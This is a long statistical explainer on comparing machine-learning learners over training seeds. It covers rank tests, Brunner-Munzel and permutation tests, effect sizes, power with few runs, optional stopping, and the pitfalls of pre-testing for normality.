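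Suppose the network beats a under exactly half of all seeds. Each of its runs beats all n copies or none, so U is n times the number of winning runs. The number of winning runs has variance n/4, so U has variance n³/4. For large n, the tie-corrected formula gives a variance of only 7n³/48. The formula's standard deviation is therefore √(7/12), or about 0.76, times the true one, and the usual cut-off of 1.96 corresponds to only 1.50 true standard deviations. As a result, a nominal 5 per cent test rejects about 13 per cent of the time. Without the tie correction, it would reject about 11 per cent of the time.

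More copies of a make the problem worse. With 100 copies of a and eight runs of the network, every result except four wins and four losses is significant, and 73 per cent of experiments give a significant result.

The *sign test* is the right tool here. It uses the score a only once and counts how many runs of the network beat it. If P(B>A) is one half, each run is like a fair coin toss, so the p-value comes from the binomial distribution. The usual convention is to drop runs that score exactly a. With 100 runs, the sign test requires 61 wins for significance at the 5 per cent level, while the rank test with 100 copies of a requires only 58. With seven wins in eight runs, the sign test gives a p-value of 18/256, or 0.070, while the rank test with eight copies of a gives 0.007.

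This closely resembles the eight-run example. No B score falls between two A scores, so A's eight scores act almost like a single number, and the evidence about P(A>B) comes from seven B runs that beat that number and one that didn't. Viewed this way, the evidence that B usually wins corresponds to a p-value closer to 0.07 than to 0.010.

### The Brunner-Munzel test

The Brunner-Munzel test keeps the estimate of P(B>A) but replaces the variance formula with one that doesn't assume identical distributions. It modifies the Mann-Whitney test in roughly the way Welch's t-test modifies Student's.

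Oku explains the variance with a table that has a row for each run of A and a column for each run of B. A cell contains 1 if B's run wins, ½ for a tie and 0 if it loses. The average of all the cells is the estimate P̂ of P(B>A). Replacing one run of A with a new one changes one row, and the spread of the existing row totals indicates how large such a change tends to be. The column totals do the same for B. If s_A² is the sample variance of the row totals and s_B² that of the column totals, the estimated variance of P̂ is

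s² = s_A²/(n_A n_B²) + s_B²/(n_A² n_B).

The test divides P̂ − ½ by s and compares the result with a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom come from a formula like Welch's.

In the eight-run example, every run of A loses to the same seven runs of B, so every row total is 7 and s_A² is zero. The column totals are seven 8s and one 0, with a variance of 8. This gives s² = 8/(64 × 8) = 1/64 and s = 0.125. The statistic is 0.375/0.125 = 3.0 with 7 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.020, twice that of the Mann-Whitney test.

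The corresponding 95 per cent interval for P(B>A) runs from 0.58 to 1.17, but a probability can't exceed 1. Oku describes an alternative that calculates the interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps it between 0 and 1. This second interval runs from 0.43 to 0.98. Unlike the first, it includes one half, so the two standard approximations disagree about significance, and eight runs are too few to resolve the disagreement.

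In small samples, the formula can also fail when one learner wins every pair, as B does without its failed run. All the row totals are equal, as are all the column totals, so the estimated variance is zero and the statistic is undefined. Statisticians then substitute a small positive variance, but the choice of value is arbitrary and affects the p-value.

### Studentised permutation tests

A permutation test shuffles the labels A and B among the observed scores many times and counts how often the result is as extreme as the real one. The exact Mann-Whitney test is a permutation test. Chung and Romano explain why it can go wrong and how to fix it.

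After shuffling, each group is a mixture of both learners' runs, so the two groups have the same spread even if the learners don't. The shuffled values of U therefore vary by the wrong amount. The remedy is to *studentise* the statistic, which means dividing the difference by its estimated standard error and recalculating both in every shuffle. In large samples, the real statistic and the shuffled ones then both follow a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, whatever the two spreads are. If the two distributions are identical, the test is still exact at any sample size. *Asymptotically valid and exact permutation tests based on two-sample U-statistics* (2016) applies this to the rank test and provides tables of critical values.

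Brunner and Munzel's statistic is the natural choice for the eight-run example. Of the 12,870 labellings, 280 give a value of at least 3.0 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.022. The test still works when the groups separate completely, because only the two fully separated orderings have an infinite statistic, and they count as the most extreme.

The guarantee for unequal distributions holds only in large samples. Nowak and colleagues simulated two learners, one with three times the spread of the other. The permutation version of the Brunner-Munzel test had a false positive rate of 5.5 per cent with seven runs of each learner, and 6.4 per cent with ten runs of the stable learner and seven of the unstable one. The ordinary Mann-Whitney test had rates of 7.2 and 8.1 per cent. Oku repeats a recommendation to use the permutation version if either sample has fewer than about ten observations.

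Oku considers a newer method, the C² test, better still when each learner has 15 or more runs, particularly at strict thresholds such as 0.005. He expects it to take time to reach standard software, whereas the Brunner-Munzel test is already in SciPy as `scipy.stats.brunnermunzel`, as Okumura Lab's *Brunner-Munzel検定* shows. *Psychologists Should Use Brunner-Munzel’s Instead of Mann-Whitney’s U Test* recommends the Brunner-Munzel test in general. The case for it is stronger when the learners come from different families, because their spreads are rarely equal. If the spreads are similar, the Brunner-Munzel and Mann-Whitney tests hardly differ, so switching has little downside.

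### Effect sizes to report with a rank test

A rank test's p-value doesn't show how often B wins or by how much, and with thousands of runs even a trivial advantage becomes significant. The estimate of P(B>A) is itself an effect size. *Cliff's delta* is the same quantity on a scale from −1 to 1, the share of pairs B wins minus the share it loses:

δ = 2P(B>A) − 1.

In the example, delta is (56 − 8)/64 = 0.75. Bouthillier and colleagues set a threshold of 0.75 for the probability of outperforming, which corresponds to a delta of 0.5. A paper that reports "0.75" should therefore name the measure.

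The *Hodges-Lehmann shift* is the median of the differences over all pairs, in the units of the score. In the example, eight of the 64 differences B − A lie between −6.3 and −5.6, and the other 56 lie between 0.2 and 1.5. The median of all 64 is 0.8 points, although A and B have equal means. Deleting the failed run would raise the median only to 0.85.

If one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, this median estimates the size of the shift, and the exact Mann-Whitney distribution gives a confidence interval for it. With eight runs of each learner, the 95 per cent interval runs from the 14th smallest difference to the 14th largest, here 0.4 to 1.1 points. Welch's interval for the difference in means was −2.0 to +2.0. The rank interval is much narrower because it relies on the assumption of a pure shift, which B's failed run plainly contradicts. Without that assumption, 0.8 is still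 the median difference between a random run of B and a random run of A in these data, but the interval has no guaranteed coverage. Neither the median nor the interval reflects how bad a failed run is.

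## Three to fifty runs: false positives and power

Many studies use fewer than the eight runs per learner in the invented example. With three runs per learner, the exact two-sided Mann-Whitney test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level, however far apart the learners' scores are.

### The smallest p-value a rank test can give

With n runs each of learners A and B, there are (2n)!/(n!)² ways to order the labels, all equally likely if the two score distributions are identical. The most extreme result is complete separation, where every run of one learner beats every run of the other. This happens in only two orderings, one in each direction, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of orderings.

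| Runs of each learner | Orderings | Smallest p-value | False positive rate at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 4.1% |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 | 5.0% |

The last column starts well below 5 per cent because a rank test on few runs has few possible p-values. With five runs, the smallest are 0.008, 0.016, 0.032 and 0.056, so a threshold of 0.05 has the same effect as one of 0.032. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (2026) states that, for permutation tests that enumerate every relabelling, the false positive rate equals the threshold when the threshold is a possible p-value and is lower otherwise.

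Extra runs of the faster-to-train learner lower the smallest p-value the Mann-Whitney U test can give. Three runs of a network and five of a boosted-tree model have 56 possible orderings, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.036. This limit matters again when testing several pairs of learners, because the Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Five runs of each learner can give a significant result with six comparisons (a threshold of 0.0083) but not with seven (0.0071).

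With three runs per learner, the smallest p-value an exact two-sided rank test can give is 0.10, which occurs when all three runs of one learner beat all three of the other. For the same runs, the normal approximation without a continuity correction gives 0.0495, and an ordinary t-test on the ranks gives 0.021. If a two-sided rank test on this few runs is significant at the 0.05 level, the software used an approximation.

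The lowest possible p-value is even higher when runs are paired. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compares two ways of training a language model on the same three seeds and finds differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, all in the same direction. Its exact test uses the eight ways of assigning plus and minus signs to these differences. Two of the eight are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.25, the lowest possible with three pairs. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

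Welch's t-test has no such limit, because it uses the distances between scores. If A scores 84.1, 84.2 and 84.3, and B scores 84.4, 84.5 and 84.6, Welch's p-value is 0.021. Adding 0.7 to each of B's scores lowers it to 0.0003, while the rank test gives 0.10 both times. But Welch's small p-values are reliable only if the scores are close enough to normally distributed, and three runs are far too few to check that.

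### False positive rates in simulations

Colas and colleagues (2019) compared six tests: Student's t-test, Welch's t-test, the Mann-Whitney test, a t-test on ranks, a permutation test and a bootstrap test (which resamples the runs to get a confidence interval for the difference in means). They drew artificial scores from a normal distribution, a lognormal distribution with a long tail of high values, and a bimodal distribution that mixed two normal distributions equally. Each distribution was scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but in some comparisons they doubled one learner's standard deviation.

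They also trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on a simulated running robot and drew samples from the real scores. To measure false positives, they aligned the centres of the two distributions and counted how often each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level in 1,000 simulated experiments. With that many experiments, a measured rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

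| Distributions compared | Welch's t-test | Mann-Whitney test |
|---|---|---|
| Two normals, equal or unequal spreads | about 5% | about 5% |
| Two bimodals, one with twice the spread | slightly above 5% with fewer than 10 runs | above 10% at every sample size |
| Two lognormals, one with twice the spread | about 7%, even with 50 runs | at most 5% with more than 10 runs |
| Normal and lognormal, equal spreads | slightly above 5% | very high, rising with more runs |
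| Normal and lognormal with twice the spread | about 10%, even with many runs | very high |

The bootstrap test gave too many false positives with fewer than about 40 runs, even when both learners had the same distribution. Resampling five runs understates their variance by a fifth, and the test does not allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread, as the t-distribution does. These faults produce a false positive rate of about 12 per cent for normal scores with five runs of each learner.

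Colas and colleagues also warn against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs. But an exact permutation test's false positive rate can't exceed the nominal level when the two distributions are identical, so the excess false positives they found with very few runs probably come from their implementation. Leaving the observed labelling out of the count would have this effect.

They conclude that researchers should use Welch's test, with a stricter significance level such as 0.01 when in doubt, and avoid the Mann-Whitney test unless they have carefully checked its assumptions.

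### Which rejections were false

The evidence against the rank test is weaker than the table suggests. Colas and colleagues made the medians equal for the two rank tests and the means equal for the other tests, but equal medians do not guarantee that P(A>B) is one half.

Suppose A's scores follow a standard lognormal distribution (the exponential of a standard normal variable), rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 and shifted to have the same median as B's standard normal scores. A then beats B in about 56 per cent of comparisons, and a rank test should detect this advantage more often as the number of runs grows. Colas and colleagues call the rise in rejections a bias caused by the lognormal's long tail, but much of it is power to detect that P(A>B) is above one half.

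Their other results fit this explanation. If both learners have lognormal scores of this shape with equal medians, and one has twice the spread, the one with the wider spread scores higher in about 47 per cent of comparisons. This is close to one half, and the rank test did keep to its intended false positive rate in this case.

The Mann-Whitney U test's false positive rate of above 10 per cent in the bimodal case is a real fault. An even mixture of two equally wide normals is symmetric, so doubling its spread leaves P(A>B) at one half. The rate is close to the maximum of about 11 per cent for equal numbers of runs with very unequal spreads. The Brunner-Munzel test was designed for this problem, but Colas and colleagues did not include it.

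The same choice distorts the power figures when the distributions differ in shape. With 20 runs of each learner and a shift of half a standard deviation, the Mann-Whitney test had 90 per cent power and Welch's test 31 per cent for a normal distribution compared with a wider lognormal one. For a lognormal distribution compared with a wider bimodal one, the Mann-Whitney test had under 5 per cent power and Welch's test 32 per cent. The Mann-Whitney test was being used to detect a shift in medians and Welch's test a shift in means, so neither result shows which test is better.

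The comparison is fair when the two distributions differ only by a shift. These are the simulated powers for a shift of half a standard deviation:

| Shape of both distributions | Welch, 20 runs | Mann-Whitney, 20 runs | Welch, 50 runs | Mann-Whitney, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 34% | 32% | 69% | 68% |
| Bimodal | 33% | 36% | 69% | 74% |
| Lognormal | 40% | 63% | 72% | 96% |

For lognormal scores, the Mann-Whitney U test reached 80 per cent power with 30 runs, while Welch's t-test needed more than 50. Two versions of the same learner could plausibly have score distributions with the same skewed shape, but a random forest and a neural network probably would not.

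Welch's test also gives too many false positives when scores are skewed and spreads are unequal, with rates of 7 and 10 per cent. The suggestion to use a stricter significance level is sensible but untested, since Colas and colleagues ran these simulations only at 0.05. Every result significant at 0.01 is also significant at 0.05, so the stricter level must lower the false positive rate, probably to below 5 per cent. The rate may stay above 1 per cent, because skewness distorts the extreme tail of the t statistic's distribution the most.

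### Runs needed for 80 per cent power

If both learners have standard deviation σ and n runs each, the standard error of the difference in means is σ√(2/n). A standardised effect of d is therefore d√(n/2) standard errors. For 80 per cent power, it has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, where 1.96 is the cut-off for significance and 0.84 is the margin that a normal variable clears 80 per cent of the time. Solving for n gives

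n ≈ 15.7/d².

Using the t-distribution adds one or two runs, which gives the textbook values in the table. Colas and colleagues report noticeably higher figures for small effects.

| Standardised effect | Textbook runs per learner | Colas and colleagues | Their simulated power for Welch's test (normal scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | about 100 | 69% with 50 runs, 94% with 100 |
| 1 | 17 | about 20 | 55% with 10 runs, 86% with 20 |
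| 2 | 6 | 5 to 10 | 77% with 5 runs, 99% with 10 |

The gap arises because they tested only 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 runs and reported roughly the first size that exceeded 80 per cent power. Their simulations agree with the textbook values. Testing at 0.01 instead of 0.05 takes about 50 per cent more runs, for example about 26 instead of 17 for an effect size of 1.

Another of their results is probably reversed. They report that telling SAC from TD3 with 80 per cent power took 10 to 15 runs for tests of means and 15 to 20 for rank tests, but the column labels in the table behind this claim have almost certainly been swapped. The table gives the Mann-Whitney test a power of 11 per cent with two runs and 20 per cent with three, although that test cannot reject the null hypothesis with so few runs, and it gives Student's t-test zero power. With the labels corrected, the rank test needed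 10 to 15 runs and Welch's test needed 15 to 20, which also fits the textbook figure of about 20 for the measured effect size of 0.93.

Researchers rarely know the standardised effect beforehand. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest difference worth detecting and estimating the spread from a pilot study. A pilot of five runs underestimates the standard deviation by about 6 per cent on average, and an estimate 40 per cent too low is quite possible. In their example, an error of that size reduces the planned number of runs from 17 to 7, which would detect the difference slightly less than half the time. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main study than the calculated number.

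The calculations assume a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The example in which five seeds gave a p-value of 0.1 used a two-sided test. For that test, the miss rates would be roughly 63 per cent with five seeds and 30 per cent with ten, instead of 51 and 19 per cent.

### What three seeds can detect

Several 2026 papers train each variant under three seeds. With three runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean extends 4.30 standard errors on either side. This multiplier comes from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises using t-based multipliers when runs are few. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, an interval from three normally distributed scores would contain the true mean only 81 per cent of the time.

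*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, also uses two degrees of freedom for each training condition, although its standard error combines variation between seeds with variation between the people filmed. To compare two conditions, it uses a version of Welch's formula that gives more degrees of freedom when most of the uncertainty comes from the people filmed.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the three paired differences have a mean of 0.023 and a standard error of 0.011. With the t multiplier for two degrees of freedom, 4.30, the 95% interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the data are compatible with no benefit or with one three times the estimate. The normal multiplier, 1.96, would have given an interval whose lower end was just above zero.

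For two learners with three runs each and equal spreads, the observed difference in mean scores must be at least 2.27 standard deviations to be significant. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the correct formula but a value of about 1.6, which is too low. A true difference must be about 3.1 standard deviations to be detected 80 per cent of the time, or slightly more with Welch's test. If scores are normally distributed, a learner that far ahead wins more than 98 per cent of comparisons between single runs. Three seeds are therefore reliable mainly for detecting differences so large that one run of each learner would nearly always rank the two correctly.

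Such differences do occur. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained a new kind of language model and three alternatives with three seeds each. One-sided Welch tests comparing the new model with two of the alternatives gave absolute t-values of 6.8 and 7.9, with p-values of about 0.002. These t-values correspond to leads of 5.5 and 6.4 standard deviations. With leads that large, the two sets of three scores can't overlap, so a one-sided Mann-Whitney test would have given a p-value of exactly 0.05. The researchers ran multiple seeds at only one model size, and their main results come from single runs.

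Smaller differences are harder to detect with three seeds. Chanin trained four variants of a sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting the internal activity of language models, under three seeds. On nine of 34 metrics, a different variant was best under each seed. If the four variants were identical, this would happen on any given metric with probability 3/8.

*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov, 2026) uses three seeds per model and calls a difference significant if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. A difference of exactly that size gives t = 2.45 and p = 0.07, so the rule is somewhat looser than the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper also says that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not a smaller one. That is optimistic unless "large" means about three standard deviations, because the rule would miss a true difference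 of two standard deviations almost half the time.

Published improvements can be far smaller. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studies image generators scored by FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones. The standard deviation across training seeds was typically 1.3 per cent of the score, or about 0.2 for a model with an FID of 15. Published methods routinely differ by 0.1, which is half a standard deviation. The paper recommends at least 25 training seeds to bring the interval for one method's mean below ±0.1. By its formula, 15 would be enough at the typical spread, and the noisier models need about 25. But detecting a gap of 0.1 between two methods with 80 per cent power would take about 60 runs of each. With three runs of each, Welch's test detected a difference of half a standard deviation in under 5 per cent of Colas and colleagues' simulations.

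### Adding runs until the result is significant

If a researcher trains with five more seeds only when the first five give no significant result, the false positive rate rises. Suppose the two learners are identical. About 5 per cent of experiments give a significant result at the first test, and the researcher stops there, without the extra runs that might have removed the false positive. The other 95 per cent get more runs and a second test, and some of them become significant by chance.

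If a researcher tests at the 0.05 level after each equal batch of runs, and the scores are normal with a known standard deviation, the overall false positive rate is 8 per cent with two tests, 14 per cent with five and 19 per cent with ten. A researcher who keeps adding runs and testing will eventually get a significant result from two identical learners. Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates the difference, because the researcher stops when chance has pushed the means apart.

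Some extended experiments are still informative despite this. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference with five seeds per method, but a test with fifteen gave p-values below 0.002 against all four baselines. Those results would remain significant even if the 0.05 threshold were halved to allow for two tests. The paper's simulations suggest that the first test had too little power. If the baselines' worst-case errors were 1.5 times those of the new method, a Mann-Whitney test would detect the difference 33 per cent of the time with five seeds, 69 per cent with ten and 84 per cent with fifteen. These figures may be slightly too high, because the simulation resampled the five observed scores and so understated their spread.

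Testing repeatedly along a learning curve causes a similar problem. Colas and colleagues consider a researcher who tests at 100 points during training and declares a winner if at least 50 of the tests are significant. If the learners are identical, five tests are significant on average at the 0.05 level, so the chance of 50 or more is at most 5/50, or 10 per cent. Halving the significance level to 0.025 lowers this limit to 5 per cent.

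A researcher who may want to add runs can plan for two equally spaced tests, with a threshold of 0.029 at each to keep the overall false positive rate at about 5 per cent. The p-value of 0.0037 from ten seeds in Colas and colleagues' tutorial would fall below this threshold even if the ten had included the five pilot seeds. The researcher can also choose the final number of runs from the spread of the pilot scores alone, without looking at which learner is ahead. This has little effect on the false positive rate, because the spread gives almost no information about the direction or size of the difference in means.

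## Testing for normality first, then choosing the test

Many guides recommend a *two-stage procedure* for choosing between the two tests. The researcher first tests whether the scores could come from a normal distribution, then uses a t-test if they could and the Mann-Whitney U test if they could not.

### The procedure and its appeal

For a comparison over seeds, the usual version has three steps:

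1. Apply the Shapiro-Wilk test to A's scores and to B's scores, each at the 0.05 level.
2. If neither result is significant, compare the means with a t-test.
3. If either result is significant, use the Mann-Whitney test.

The procedure is attractive partly because it is explicit. Two people with the same scores get the same p-value, a script can carry it out, and researchers can specify it before the first run. It also requires no prior knowledge of the shape of the score distribution, which researchers rarely have for a new learner. Finally, it is meant to combine the t-test's slightly higher power when scores are normal with the rank test's resistance to outliers when they are not.

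Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, call testing for normality first a widely accepted procedure, and guides still teach it. Chicco, Sichenze and Jurman (2025), in *A simple guide to the use of Student's t-test, Mann-Whitney U test*, require normality for the t-test and tell readers to check it with the Shapiro-Wilk test for fewer than 50 observations and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for 50 or more. The wording of their summary table implies that a significant result establishes normality, but a significant result is evidence against normality.

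The switch at 50 is also hard to justify. IMSL's documentation gives a range of 3 to 5,000 observations for the Shapiro-Wilk test. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023), in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, review the research on such procedures and cite two studies that advise against using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for this purpose.

### How the Shapiro-Wilk statistic works

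The statistic W compares the sorted scores with the pattern that sorted normal scores would follow. Real Statistics' *Basic Concepts* sets out the calculation by hand. Sort the n scores and pair the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on inwards. Multiply the gap within each pair by a weight from a table and add the results to get b. Then

W = b² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

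where the denominator is the sum of squared deviations from the mean.

The weights are computed from the means and covariances of the sorted values in a normal sample. W is the squared correlation between the sorted scores and the weights, so it can't exceed 1 and doesn't depend on the score's units. StatsRef's *shapiro wilk* gives the minimum of W as na₁²/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs and a₁ is the largest weight. For eight runs, this is about 0.42.

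These are the weights and gaps for the eight-run example:

| Pair | Weight | Gap in A | Gap in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest | 0.605 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| Second highest and second lowest | 0.316 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third highest and third lowest | 0.174 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Middle two | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For A, b is 0.640 and the sum of squares is 0.42, so W = 0.409/0.42, or about 0.97, and the p-value is 0.93. For B, b is 4.51 and the sum of squares is 40.7, so W is about 0.50, not far above its minimum, and the p-value is about 0.00001. The two learners differ only in the outermost gap, which is larger for B because of its failed run.

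### The data choose the question

Since B's scores fail the normality test, the rule is to use the Mann-Whitney test, which gives a p-value of 0.010 in B's favour. Welch's test gave a p-value of 1 because the two means are equal. A paper following this procedure would report that the scores were not normal and that B was significantly better. Its calculations would all be correct, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know which learner scores higher on average.

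The procedure treats the two tests as interchangeable, which they aren't for learners with failed runs. Welch's t-test is about the difference in expected score, while the Mann-Whitney U test is about the probability that one learner outperforms the other. Which of these matters depends on what the user will do with the learner, and that can't be determined from the shape of the scores. Failed runs also trigger the switch to the Mann-Whitney U test, so the procedure changes the quantity being tested when the mean and the win rate are most likely to disagree.

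The problem grows when a study compares several learners. Five learners make ten pairs. If one learner fails the normality test, four of the ten tests will compare win rates and six will compare means, all in the same table of p-values.

### Why a normality test is a poor guide

Even if both tests did answer the same question, there would be reasons to doubt the rule.

**The normality test has little power when there are few runs.** Suppose B's eighth run had scored 84.2 instead of 78.5. That is 1.1 points below the average of the other seven runs, or five times their standard deviation. W would be 0.84 and the p-value 0.08, so B would pass. According to Shamsudheen and Hennig, several authors recommend a higher threshold for the pre-test, such as 0.15 or 0.20. B would then fail the test because of the run at 84.2, but a higher threshold still wouldn't detect the risk of a failed run if the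 sample didn't include one.

*Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) quotes the statisticians Fay and Proschan, who advise that the choice "should not be based on a test of normality". Shamsudheen and Hennig report that Fay and Proschan's reason is also the low power of normality tests, which tend to miss the distributions that cause problems for the t-test.

**With many runs, even trivial departures from normality become significant.** With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the sample skewness is about 0.08 for normal scores, so a test will usually detect a true skewness of 0.3. Following the rule then means discarding the t-test because of an asymmetry that hardly affects it. Many of the rejections in Coakley and Gundersen's study were also of mild departures.

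**The t-test needs the difference in means to be nearly normal, but the pre-test checks individual scores.** The mean of those 1,000 runs has a skewness of only about 0.01. With eight runs from an exponential distribution, the mean has a skewness of 0.7, which is large enough to matter, but the Shapiro-Wilk test fails to detect the non-normality more than half the time. The pre-test is therefore least likely to detect non-normal scores when there are few runs, which is when they affect the t-test most.

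**The pre-test changes which samples reach the second test.** A t-test's error rate is calculated over all samples that the two learners could produce, but after a pre-test, the t-test is applied only to samples that looked normal. In the extreme case, which Shamsudheen and Hennig call the *misspecification paradox*, the scores are normal, but the samples that pass are no longer ordinary normal samples because the pre-test has removed those that looked non-normal.

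The paradox is harmless for normal scores, because W is then statistically independent of the sample's mean and standard deviation, but it is harmful for learners with failed runs. For example, a stable learner A might have exactly the same mean over all seeds, 84.96, as the version of B that fails under one seed in twenty. Eight runs of B without a failure average about 85.3, so B appears to lead by 0.34 points. Of the experiments without a failure, about 90 per cent pass both normality tests, and nearly 80 per cent show a significant difference under Welch's test.

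Welch's test used alone does badly here too, giving false positives in about half of all experiments. The normality pre-test doesn't protect against this, because the samples that pass it are mainly the misleading ones, and readers may trust them more because they passed.

### What happened in simulations

Rochon and colleagues measured both the *conditional* error rate among samples assigned to a given test by the pre-test and the *overall* error rate of the procedure. They drew pairs of samples from an exponential, a uniform or a normal distribution, with 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 observations in each sample. In the second stage, they used Student's t-test or the Mann-Whitney test at the 0.05 level.

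They applied the pre-test in two ways. The first was to test each sample separately and require both to pass. The second was to subtract each sample's mean from its observations, pool the resulting *residuals* and test them once. The table shows false positive rates for exponential data with the pre-test at the 0.05 level.

| Observations per sample | t-test, after both samples pass | t-test, after pooled residuals pass | Whole procedure, separate tests | Whole procedure, pooled residuals |
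|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9% | 9.6% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 12.7% | 31.7% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| 30 | 15.3% | 61.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 40 | 16.8% | 83.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 18.8% | no figure | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Without any pre-test, the t-test's rate on exponential data was between 4.4 and 5.1 per cent.

The very high rates in the third column probably arise because exponential data have a sharp lower edge. If the two samples have different means, subtracting those means shifts the two edges apart, and the pooled residuals look smoother and more normal. Pairs whose means happen to differ are therefore more likely to pass the pre-test. Uniform data, which have two sharp edges, showed the same effect, with a conditional rate of 37.7 per cent for 50 observations.

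Pre-testing can also inflate the rank test's false-positive rate. Among pairs that failed the pre-test, the rate was 23.3 per cent when each sample had ten observations from a uniform distribution and was pre-tested separately at the strict level of 0.005. Rochon and colleagues explain that usually only one sample of the pair is extreme enough to fail, and an extreme sample next to an ordinary one looks like a real difference.

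The overall rates stay near 5 per cent because the worst conditional rates apply to very few samples. Each overall rate is the average of the two conditional rates, weighted by how often the pre-test selects each test. With 30 or more exponential observations, the Shapiro-Wilk test rejects normality for nearly every pair of samples, so the t-test hardly ever runs. Rochon and colleagues conclude that the procedure is formally incorrect but does little harm in the cases they examined, and that the worst one can say is that it's unnecessary.

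That reassurance is limited, because every false positive simulation drew both samples from the same distribution. Their means were equal and neither sample tended to beat the other, so both null hypotheses were true and it made no difference which one the procedure tested. The simulations also included no unequal spreads, which are common when learners come from different families. When scores fail the pre-test, the procedure uses the ordinary Mann-Whitney test, which can produce too many false positives when spreads are unequal, especially with unequal numbers of runs.

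### Testing for equal variances first

If the scores pass the normality test, some versions of the procedure also test for equal variances to choose between Student's t-test and Welch's.

The result can depend on which variance test the software runs. *Levene's test* compares the average distance of each group's scores from the group mean, and the *Brown-Forsythe test* uses the median instead. *To preliminary test or not to preliminary test, that is the question* (Derrick, 2018) gives an example with twelve observations per group. Levene's test is significant (p = 0.030), which leads to Welch's test and a p-value of 0.051. The Brown-Forsythe test is not significant (p = 0.071), which leads to Student's test and a p-value of 0.046. SPSS and Minitab both report a "Levene's test", but SPSS uses the mean and Minitab uses the median.

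In the eight-run example, the F-test, which uses the ratio of the two variances, gives a p-value below 0.0001. Levene's test gives 0.065 and the Brown-Forsythe test 0.35, so a researcher using either at the 0.05 level could assume equal variances. Both tests compare the runs' average distance from the centre of their group, and B's failed run makes B's distances so uneven that the difference in averages is not significant.

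Shamsudheen and Hennig found no study that recommended a variance pre-test for default use. Pre-testing beats Welch's test only for particular sample sizes and variance ratios, and then only slightly. In one of the studies they review, Rasch and colleagues tested the full sequence of normality test, variance test and main test, and recommended always using Welch's test instead.

Derrick's own simulations give better results for the full sequence. With samples of 5 to 30 observations, its false positive rate was 5.7 to 6.3 per cent for normal data with unequal variances, and 3.8 to 5.8 per cent when both samples came from the same skewed distribution. These figures seem to average over different combinations of sample sizes, which could hide larger errors. Derrick cites an earlier finding that a Levene pre-test gives too many false positives when the smaller sample has the larger variance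 and too few in the opposite case. The simulations also did not combine skewness with unequal spreads. Since Welch's test has so little disadvantage when variances are equal, a variance pre-test can add hardly any benefit.

### The defence of combined procedures

Shamsudheen and Hennig think the literature is too pessimistic about pre-testing in general. They argue that no model is ever exactly true, so a pre-test's failure to guarantee normality is not a strong objection to using it. They would judge the whole procedure by how it performs against each test used alone.

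The simulation used samples of 20 and 30 observations. It applied Welch's test when the data passed a Shapiro-Wilk test on pooled residuals and the Mann-Whitney test otherwise. The table shows power when the means differed by 1. The t₃ distribution is symmetric with heavy tails, and the skew normal is mildly asymmetric.

| Distribution | Welch alone | Mann-Whitney alone | Two-stage | False positives, two-stage |
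|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.2% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 5.1% |
| t₃ | 58.7% | 74.2% | 73.0% | 5.2% |
| Exponential | 66.1% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 4.8% |
| Skew normal | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.7% | 5.3% |

In three of the four rows, the two-stage procedure performs about as well as the better single test, or slightly better. It therefore gives researchers who don't know which distribution to expect some protection against choosing the worse test.

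They also prove a general result. Suppose a share λ of a field's datasets meet the t-test's assumptions and the rest violate them in one particular way. Let D₁ be the t-test's advantage in power on the first kind of dataset and D₂ the rank test's advantage on the second. At the value of λ where the two tests have equal average power, the two-stage procedure beats both by

[D₁D₂/(D₁ + D₂)] × (r₂ − r₁),

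where r₁ and r₂ are the pre-test's rejection rates on the two kinds of data. The formula assumes that the pre-test's result is independent of the main tests' results, though approximate independence is enough for some gain.

For any mixture of the normal and t₃ rows, the two-stage procedure has at most about 1.2 percentage points more power than the better single test. It reaches that maximum when about 92 per cent of datasets are normal, where the two single tests have equal average power. The procedure is mainly useful for avoiding a bad choice, such as Welch's test for t₃ data.

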